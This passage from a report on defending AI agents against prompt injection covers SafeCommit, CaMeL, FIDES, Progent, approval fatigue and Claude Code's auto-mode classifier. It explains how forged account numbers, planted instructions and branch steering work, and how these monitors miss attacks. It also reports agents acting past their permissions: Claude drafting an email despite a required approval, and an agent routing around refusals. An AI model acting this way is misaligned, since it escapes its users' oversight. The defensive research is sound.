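SafeCommit then chooses the probe that it expects to remove the most blocking states relative to the resources it uses. Checking who owns the directory and whether its path now leads elsewhere can rule out shared results. Looking up the address in the company's directory can rule out a bad recipient. Asking the user "are you sure?" may settle neither, since the user may not know that the directory has changed. If the ownership check leaves doubt, the agent can move the files somewhere recoverable instead of deleting them.

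The method depends on a good set $W$. SafeCommit gives each proposed state a score for how badly it fits the evidence, and drops those above a threshold. To set the threshold, the designers take past cases in which they know the true state and sort the scores that those true states received. For a 5% error target and 2,000 past cases, the threshold is the score in position

$$\lceil 2001 \times 0.95 \rceil = 1901.$$

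If a new case resembles the past ones, the true state will stay in $W$ at least 95% of the time. This technique is called *conformal prediction*.

An action that is safe in every state in $W$ can be unsafe in reality only if the true state is missing from $W$. There are two ways for that to happen. With probability $\beta$, nobody proposed the true state at all. With probability at most $\alpha$, the threshold removed it after someone had proposed it. So

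$$P(\text{unsafe action}) \le \beta + (1-\beta)\alpha \le \alpha + \beta.$$

If $\alpha$ is 5% and the system's candidate states omit the true state in 10% of cases, the bound is $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 14.5\%$. Better calibration reduces only $\alpha$. The bound also assumes that the system has correct rules for which actions are safe in each state.

Akewar and Ranjan tested the method in a simulator with outdated, conflicting and poisoned memories and with permissions that had changed. They set $\alpha$ to 5%.

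| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | Average probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible state | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0 |
| Make one random probe, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0.64 |
| SafeCommit without probes | 2.5% | 44.7% | 0 |
| SafeCommit | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0.55 |

One randomly chosen probe cut unsafe actions from 41.2% to 4.8%. SafeCommit, which chooses its probes carefully and has a rule for when to act, cut them to 2.6% with slightly fewer probes. That further reduction is worthwhile, but a developer who cannot build the full system would get most of the benefit in this simulator from a single simple check.

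The simulator also made the task easier, because each case had only three to six possible states, the probes always gave the right answer, and the true state was always among those proposed. When the researchers left out the true state in about 10% of cases, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%. The system never asked for help in those tests, because the remaining states could all imply the same wrong action. For an agent working from real emails and files, $\beta$ may well be the larger term, and it is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the states that the system failed to consider.

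The proof also assumes that $W$ contains the true state with probability at least $1-\alpha$ when the agent stops checking and acts. The calibration described above supports this for one check at a fixed point, but SafeCommit stops as soon as no remaining state blocks an action. This can happen because it wrongly dropped the true state, if that was the state blocking the action.

Suppose the system recalculates its scores after each probe and has a 5% chance of ruling out the true state each time. Over three rounds, the chance of ruling it out at least once could be as high as 15%, and the agent might act in whichever round that happened, so the 5% guarantee would no longer follow. The simulator avoids this problem because its probes are always right. A real probe can return an outdated permission or a cached file listing, which could rule out the true state.

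Akewar and Ranjan acknowledge that repeated decisions need more care, and suggest dividing the total allowed risk among the actions, using statistical methods that stay valid at every step, or certifying again after each action that changes something. Dividing a 5% allowance evenly over three rounds would mean calibrating each to about 1.7%, which would keep more states in $W$ and require more probes.

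The target also applies to all cases, not only those where the agent acts. Without probes, SafeCommit took an unsafe action in 2.5% of cases, but it acted in only 47.2% of cases, so about 5.3% of its actions were unsafe. A company that wants at most one in 20 of its payments to be bad therefore has to set the target below 5%. It also has to recalibrate when its tools, its policies or the attackers' methods change, because the past cases then no longer resemble the new ones.

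## Checks on the plan and on the data that fills it

StateWise and SafeCommit check the facts behind an action after the agent proposes it. But text the agent reads while working can change what it proposes.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice, using the bank details in the supplier's email. A hostile email might get the agent to do something extra, such as forwarding the company's correspondence to a stranger. That attack changes the *control flow*, which is the selection and order of the tool calls. The email might instead give the attacker's account number, so that the agent makes exactly the calls the user wanted but pays the attacker. That attack changes the *data flow*, which is the set of values passed from one call to the next.

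### Planning before reading

An agent can protect its control flow by writing its whole plan before it reads anything from outside, and then keeping the plan fixed. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) calls this design *plan-then-execute*. Instructions in an email that the agent opens while carrying out the plan cannot add steps to it.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a related design with two models. A privileged model plans and can call tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers by name, without receiving their content.

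Neither design protects the data flow. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, repeats an example from Google DeepMind researchers. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The plan is sound, but an instruction planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that an attacker could tamper with a reply the quarantined model drafts and use it to carry new injections to the user's coworkers.

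### CaMeL

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is the DeepMind researchers' answer. It keeps the two models and adds an interpreter that tracks where each value came from. For the supplier's invoice, the plan might look like this:

```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Supplier")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", email)
send_money(recipient=account, amount=1200)
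```

CaMeL works as follows:

1. **Write the plan.** The privileged model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. **Run it.** The interpreter executes the program and calls the tools. The results go into variables that the privileged model never reads.
3. **Extract values.** Where the program needs something from untrusted text, the quarantined model returns it in a fixed format, such as an account number.
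4. **Track sources.** The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags, so `account` is tagged as coming from the email.
5. **Check each call.** Before a tool runs, a policy written in ordinary code receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

A payment policy could require the recipient's details to come from a trusted source. The account number from the email would fail that check even if the email were genuine, and the runtime could then refuse the payment or ask the user.

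The email can still influence the control flow by selecting among branches the program already contains, but it cannot add new ones. For example, if the program pays overdue invoices immediately and schedules payment for the rest, the email can determine which happens. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this *branch steering*.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

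Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, pairing each of 16 tasks with nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so planning before reading the data is generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan could already contain everything the attack needed, so only a check on the data could help.

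With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished. But it completed only 37.5% of the tasks when no attack was present, about half its rate with the policies off. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to act on something it has read, which the policies forbid.

With the policies off, a few attacks succeeded, including two that the fixed plan should have stopped. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file could trigger any of them even though the plan was fixed.

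CaMeL has more trouble with open-ended work. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that, on a different benchmark, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed 31.0% of tasks. It completed no tasks for three of the seven agents (GitHub, shopping and daily life) because the planner could not work out the full flow of data in advance.

Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent whose plans can explicitly endorse an untrusted value. It completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies on, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a text file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. Once a plan endorses the file, a check on sources can't distinguish a real payment request from a forged one. The model that writes the plan also selects what to endorse, and the basic design doesn't stop it from endorsing too much.

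The tags can be wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL updates a variable's tag only when the program assigns the variable a value. Suppose a plan sets "safe to pay" to yes, then changes it to no if the quarantined model finds a problem in the email. If a forged email causes the model to report no problem, the second assignment never runs, and "safe to pay" keeps its trusted tag even though the email determined its value. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that secrets can leak in a similar way, because the branch a program takes can reveal something about the data that determined which branch ran.

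Randori runs on an interpreter without this flaw. Garby and colleagues proved in Lean that if a program endorses nothing, untrusted values cannot affect the results the policy protects, except by stopping the program from finishing.

### When one agent instructs another

The latest follow-up, by Peters-Gill and colleagues, tests whether CaMeL still works when a coordinating agent delegates subtasks to others. In their example, every agent runs CaMeL. A user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the applicant database contains a planted instruction. The coordinator pastes the summary, without reading it, into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treats the message as its user's request, reads the planted instruction, and also emails the applicants' details to an outsider.

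Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner cannot see the data. They tested it on five models with 949 attacks each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL.

The average hides a large difference between models. With no defence, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded on GPT-4.1 and none on GPT-5.5, so the benchmark could not show any benefit from defending GPT-5.5, the stronger model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt to their target have beaten every frontier model in large public tests. They also ran CaMeL without data policies, so these figures cover only control flow, and a forged account number could still have reached a payment.

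The drop in task completion seems to shrink as models improve. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. For those two, Multi-CaMeL lowered it by less than one point more than CaMeL did. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the agent had committed to a program before seeing the data. In several cases, one agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data from a nearby period instead, and the program continued without adjusting for the different dates.

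### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the agent plan as it goes. It labels every message as trusted or untrusted, and also records who may read it. The planner's context has a label too, and as with PPMF's merged notes the least trusted content sets it, so a single outside email makes the whole context untrusted. If $\sqcup$ stands for combining labels in this way, then before a consequential call with arguments $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ the runtime can require

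$$\ell_{\text{call}} \sqcup \ell_{a_1} \sqcup \cdots \sqcup \ell_{a_n} = \text{trusted},$$

where $\ell_{\text{call}}$ is the label of the context in which the model chose the call. A second policy prevents leaks by allowing a message only if all its recipients may read everything in it.

An ordinary agent with these rules could do almost nothing after opening its first email. FIDES therefore hides any part of a tool's result that would lower the context's label, storing the text in a variable and giving the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model process it while keeping its own context trusted.

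A developer can relax the rule for some arguments. For instance, a message's text might come from an untrusted web page, while its recipient must be trusted. For a payment, the rule has to cover the account number, because a policy that checked only how the agent chose the call would allow a hidden variable containing the forged number.

FIDES differs from CaMeL mainly when the next step depends on what the agent reads. If a user asks the agent to complete today's to-do list, CaMeL's planner has to write a program for tasks it has not seen. FIDES can open the variable that holds the list, read it and plan from there. Its context is then untrusted, so it can no longer take most consequential actions without a person's approval.

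FIDES also has an intermediate option, in which the planner sends the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting, and receives only the answer. A one-bit answer is too small to hold an injected instruction, so a policy may accept it. The answer can still be false, and each additional question lets in more information. Costa and colleagues did not use this option in their tests.

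The researchers ran FIDES and an ordinary planner on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks each completed when there was no attack, and the number of successful attacks after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark misjudged.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
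| Ordinary, with policy | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with policy | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policy stopped the attacks, and hiding the text recovered some of the lost usefulness. The Banking and Slack groups lost the most usefulness, probably because in about 43% of their tasks the next step depended on what the agent read, compared with 10% or less in the other two groups. The finding that no attacks succeeded depends on favourable labels, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company labelling its own data would not have a list of the fields that attacks use.

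### Counting the approvals a task needs

These completion rates count a blocked call as a failure, but in practice the runtime could ask someone to approve the call. Many agents already ask before every consequential call. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that earlier tests were unfair to flow policies because they compared a protected agent that could never ask for approval with an unprotected one that never needed it.

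They propose two measures. Let $v_i$ be the number of calls in task $i$ that the policy cannot clear, each of which needs a person's approval. The *human-in-the-loop load* is the sum of $v_i$ over the tasks the agent completes. The *task completion rate at k* is the share of all $n$ tasks that it completes with at most $k$ approvals each:

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{i : \text{task } i \text{ completed and } v_i \le k\}\big|.$$

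For example, if an agent completes three tasks with zero, one and four approvals and fails a fourth, its load is 5. It completes 25% of tasks with no approvals, 50% with at most one each, and 75% with no limit on approvals.

Kolluri and colleagues also changed how the agent plans. The planner in FIDES is not given the policy, so it may open a variable unnecessarily and make its context untrusted. Their agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by giving the planner each tool's policy and the current label of its context. The planner must also explain why it needs to open a variable and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. It can ask the user to endorse a variable's content instead of approving each later call, so if an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals.

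These are the results on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini:

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary, with labels and policy | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

The difference between the last two was larger with o4-mini. Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, although Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). Over AgentDojo's 97 tasks, that is about 0.27 approvals per completed task for Prudentia and 0.50 for FIDES. On WASP, a benchmark in which agents comment or vote on web pages that contain planted instructions, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The agent could do those tasks without reading the untrusted posts.

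The approval load has to be read alongside the completion rate, because an agent that fails difficult tasks also avoids the approvals those tasks would have required. The measure also counts every request as one, however hard the decision. Endorsing a ten-item email takes one click, but the user has to judge all ten items, and anything an attacker has slipped in becomes trusted too. The tests assumed that people would approve legitimate requests and stop attacks. A policy check can't replace approvals that exist for other reasons, such as catching the model's own mistakes.

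### Rules on tools and arguments

Developers can restrict the agent's tool calls instead of tracking data. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) does this with rules such as "allow a Slack message only if the recipient is Alice". Ordinary code checks each call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. Progent sits between the agent and its tools, so developers don't have to rebuild the agent.

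A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Since hostile text could influence those changes, a *solver*, a program that decides logical questions exactly, compares the old and new rules. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, Progent applies a new policy $P'$ automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Any change that would allow a new call needs approval.

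In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email from Alice. At first the agent is allowed only to search for that email. The instructions are to summarize recent emails and post the summary on Slack, so the agent needs permission to read mail and post, and someone has to approve these permissions. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, Progent automatically restricts posting to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. Even if this instruction causes the model that updates the rules to allow forwarding, the solver detects the new permission and the runtime requests approval.

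On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of usefulness, even though the tests automatically approved every expansion. Only 6% of the updates were expansions. The first set of rules alone cut the rate to 2.5%, and having a person review the rules cut it to zero. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

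Progent doesn't protect against attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. If the rules allow a payment to any account, the forged number passes. The solver may not help either, because changing "any account" to "the account in this email" is a restriction, and Progent would apply it automatically.

Rules applied to one call at a time also miss harm caused by several calls together. An agent allowed to read logs and post messages can leak a secret key to a team channel, as in the earlier example, and a limit of €1,000 per payment allows ten payments of €900. Labels can stop the leak because the secret's label carries over to the message. Stopping the split payments requires a running total. Costa and colleagues note that their runtime could keep a history of calls and check rules against it.

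Another approach is to check the whole plan before anything runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, convert a CaMeL program into a map of all the paths it could take, and use a model checker to test rules that cover several steps. One of their rules is for a security agent that can disconnect a computer from the network:

$$\text{name from quarantined model} \Rightarrow \mathbf{A}\,[\neg\,\text{disconnect}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{confirm}]$$

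$\mathbf{A}$ means "on every path" and $\mathbf{U}$ means "until". If the computer's name came from untrusted text, the agent may not disconnect that computer on any path until it has called the confirmation tool. When a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the offending path, which the planner can use to repair the plan before making any tool calls. The method assumes a loop may repeat any number of times, so it will reject some safe plans. It leaves rules about actual values, such as a payment total, to run-time checks.

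### When the plan draws on memory

All the planning designs assume that the planner starts from trusted text, but in an agent with long-term memory it may not. HERMES, for example, loads its saved notes into the system prompt. If one of them contains the forged account number, a CaMeL planner could copy the number into its program as a constant, and the interpreter would treat it as trusted. FIDES treats system and user messages as trusted by default, so the note would count as trusted there too. The objection that these systems treat memory as clean is therefore correct for any agent that loads memory this way, as Louck's stand-in for these systems did.

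The designs don't require it, however. In the formal model behind FIDES, stored data also has labels, and whatever a tool writes inherits the labels of its inputs, much as in TMA-NM. If the memory system kept the label, a note based on the supplier's email would still be untrusted when a later session retrieved it, and FIDES would hide it in a variable. A CaMeL program could fetch the note through a tool, and the interpreter would tag it like any other outside value. Peters-Gill and colleagues similarly recommend keeping conversation history out of a later planner's context if it may contain untrusted output.

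This protection makes memory less useful for planning. If the user says "pay the supplier the usual way" and the usual way is in a note, the planner needs to read the note before it can write a plan. That is safe if the note came from the user. If the agent compiled the note partly from emails, the planner has to work without it, give up its trusted context or ask for an endorsement. AgentDojo does not carry memories from one task to the next, so the results above don't show how often this would happen.

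## Who approves an action: people and classifiers

Checks on a plan or its data often end with a question to the user, and tests of these checks usually assume the user answers correctly. Studies of real approvers suggest that people often allow actions they should refuse. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now hands most approvals to a second model by default.

### What triggers a request and what it shows

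*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 deployed agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen of them had *runtime approval*, in which the agent pauses before an action until a person allows or refuses it.

The systems differ in when they ask for approval. Some ask before every command. Others run commands in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach, and ask only when a command needs something outside it. A system may also ask when a command matches a list of dangerous patterns, when the user's rules require it, or when the agent is unsure.

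The least informative approval prompts give the user no context for the action. Many prompts show the raw command, which a programmer may understand but most other people will not. A few add an explanation of the risk. The most informative displays show every changed line of a file or an outline of the whole plan, but Wang and colleagues found that these are much rarer than one-line requests to run a command.

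The user can usually allow or refuse an action, and many systems add an "always allow" button. Some let the user edit the action's arguments or return the action with comments. "Always allow" saves time, but each click widens what the agent may do without asking, and few systems make it easy to narrow the permission later. A user who chooses it for a genuine payment may be approving a forged one in advance.

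None of the 21 systems let users label data by how much they trust its source. A request to pay the supplier is therefore unlikely to show whether the account number came from the company's payment register or an email, which is what the approver most needs to know.

Users can't always tell who is approving an action. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they could neither inspect nor control. In one test, they set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. The record of the tool call marked approval as not required, and Claude said it had inferred permission from the request.

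### How carefully people decide

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the requests were harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands. The plan rejection rate is weaker evidence about safety, since a developer may reject a plan simply because it is badly designed.

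To test whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

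The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's *auto mode*, in which a model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline in attention is known as *approval fatigue*. The model's block rate stayed the same throughout.

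The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through. In this experiment, having them review everything auto mode allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The 13.6% calls for caution for several reasons. Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that did well in it. The testers were not working on their own systems, so they had less to lose than a developer guarding a company's database. The published results also omit how many harmless commands each reviewer refused, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. These objections make it hard to apply the figure to other settings, but they probably don't explain the whole gap, and they don't explain why the testers became less careful over time.

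People did considerably better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 served the user's requests and 7 went beyond them, for example by buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on actions one at a time blocked 59.6% of those that went too far.

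These participants made only 18 decisions, each described in plain language, so they had little time to get tired and no commands to interpret. They should have refused more than a third of the requests, a far higher share than a developer would normally see. They may have welcomed some of the extra actions: 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

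Letting people set rules in advance did not help. Another group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until later, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. Overall, they blocked only 97 of 245 excessive actions (39.6%).

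Developers' own accounts of how they handle requests are mixed. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

| How practitioners handle permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
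| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Look more closely at writing, deleting or gaining privileges | 76.6% |
| Look more closely at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the share who read carefully is probably lower than reported, and the share who have become careless probably higher. The answers still suggest that people want to save their attention for risky requests, which is difficult when those requests arrive among dozens of routine ones. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. An agent that learns its permissions from past approvals could learn from requests its user approved without reading.

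In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including real losses, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information for a sound decision; some reports fell into both groups. Because people mostly report failures, these numbers don't measure how often approval works, but they do show that approval fatigue can lead people to stop reviewing altogether.

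### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as the company introduced it in March 2026. Each proposed action passes through up to five stages:

1. **Rules.** Ordinary code applies the user's permission rules before any model reviews the action. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a deny rule still blocks an action, and an explicit ask rule still sends it to a person. Narrow allow rules and a built-in list of safe tools let routine actions run. Auto mode sets aside allow rules that are broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.
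2. **Project edits.** The agent may edit files inside the project directory without further review, because developers can inspect those edits through version control.
3. **Fast filter.** Everything else goes to a classifier, here a language model that decides whether to block an action. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The classifier first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block when in doubt.
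4. **Reasoning.** If the first answer is to block, the model processes the same input again and reasons step by step before it decides.
5. **Refusal.** If the decision is still to block, the runtime returns the refusal and its reason to the agent, which can look for a safer approach or ask the user. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person. If it is running without a user interface, it stops.

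The classifier's instructions contain more than 20 rules for blocking actions such as irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside the company and weakening security settings. They also list a few exceptions. By default, only the code repository in use counts as trusted, but a company can add its own domains and storage.

The hardest part of the decision is judging whether the user authorised the action. An action can help with the user's goal and still be unauthorised. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" of a software project, the classifier should not treat this as permission to delete branches from a shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

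The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The runtime removes tool results and the agent's other text. A separate probe scans tool results for hostile instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning to the main agent's context.

When an agent delegates work to a subagent, the classifier checks the task before the subagent starts, because after that anything in the task would look like the user's own request. Multi-CaMeL addresses this problem. The classifier also reviews the subagent's actions when the work comes back, but by then it can only add a warning.

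The classifier does not review project edits, so an agent that keeps its memory in an ordinary project file can save a false note without that check. A developer could remove the note with version control, but only after someone noticed it.

Auto mode became the default for individual and small-team subscribers in August 2026. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Manual mode is still the default for automated runs without an interface, applications built with Anthropic's agent toolkit, and a configuration for US health data. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

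### How often the classifier is wrong

In March, Anthropic reported results on three test sets. The first measures how often the classifier blocks harmless actions, and the other two measure how often it misses dangerous ones.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both model stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped its instructions | Dangerous action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
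| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Dangerous action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage makes the system much less disruptive. Of 10,000 harmless actions, the filter alone would block about 850 and the full process about 40. But the reasoning stage also clears some dangerous actions that the filter would have stopped, and the miss rate more than doubled on both other sets.

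The 17% is the most relevant figure for an agent that oversteps while trying to help. It comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. It treated a loosely worded request, or approval of a similar action earlier in the session, as permission. Changes to the instructions had not fixed this without causing other problems.

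Later tests used different cases and newer versions of the system, so they can't show whether the 17% has improved. In one test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then retested it, partly on attacks Anthropic had never received. On those, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

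Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This is the only comparison in which developers were working on their own systems, but they chose which mode to use. Those who chose auto mode may have been doing safer work or may have set up their projects more carefully, so the result is encouraging but doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, which are presumably much riskier than ordinary ones.

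### Reviewing an action without its sources

Withholding tool results from the classifier matters most for provenance. Hostile text usually enters through those results, so a classifier that never receives them is much harder to manipulate. Removing the agent's explanations has a similar purpose, since a mistaken agent might produce a persuasive argument that the user had already approved something.

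In Anthropic's tests, adding the tool results and explanations back made the classifier worse at detecting actions that overstepped the user's instructions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier can't determine where a value came from. In Anthropic's example, an agent proposes an action on "job abc123", which the user never mentioned. The classifier can't distinguish a job the agent found by searching from a name it made up.

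The same problem arises if the agent opens the company's payment register and the supplier's email, then proposes to pay the supplier at the account ending 4471. The classifier receives the calls that opened both sources but not their contents, so it can't determine which one the account number came from. A more capable model would not solve this, because the information is missing from its input. A note that the agent retrieves from memory through a tool is also a tool result, so the classifier would not receive the note's text or any label stored with it.

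The classifier can still be cautious, because its instructions count anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Applied strictly, this rule would block any account number, forged or genuine, that the user had not typed or confirmed. The misses in March suggest that the classifier does not always apply it strictly.

OpenAI chose differently for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that takes the user's place when Codex asks to do something outside its sandbox. According to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), this reviewer also reads shortened tool outputs and can run read-only queries, so it could look up the job, or check an account number against a register if it had access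 to one. However, reading tool outputs also exposes it to text planted in them. OpenAI notes that the reviewer offers no deterministic guarantee and evaluates only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, not what the agent does within it.

One test compared the two products, but it can't settle which design is better. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, using attacks developed against an older Claude model:

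| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. Codex's reviewer cut the attacks' success rate by more than two thirds, but the agent it protected was much more vulnerable. To isolate the effect of withholding tool results, researchers would have to test both kinds of reviewer on the same agent.

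A reviewer could also see where a value came from without seeing the text that contained it. PPMF already labels each memory from the runtime's own event log. If the runtime passed the classifier a fixed label such as "external" next to the account number, the label would indicate that the number needed confirmation, and an attacker could not put instructions in it. No published description of auto mode includes such labels.

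Anthropic now gives the classifier a few facts about the environment. The classifier receives the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and the runtime checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before an upload of code. These facts help predict what an action will do, but they don't identify the source of its arguments.

### Which decisions still need a person

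Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its engineers have acknowledged that auto mode may be worse than manual review for someone who checks every action carefully. The evidence for auto mode mostly compares it with people who click through prompts, who work very differently from a specialist reviewing one database change a week.

Sending the difficult cases to a person doesn't guarantee good decisions either. For a third group in Yan's experiment, a model approved routine actions and referred the rest to the participants. The model referred all seven excessive actions, so it made no dangerous mistakes. The participants then approved 46% of those excessive actions, slightly more than the group that had decided on everything, even though they had only ten requests to review instead of 18.

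Refusing some actions outright may be safer than asking the user to approve them. Anthropic designed the classifier in auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which takes more deliberate effort than clicking "allow".

A refusal also needs a clear scope. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, the agent stopped asking and carried on in another way. The developer could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. Similarly, a "deny" button doesn't show whether a user who refuses a payment to the supplier's new account wants the agent to use the old account or to pay nothing until someone has phoned the supplier.

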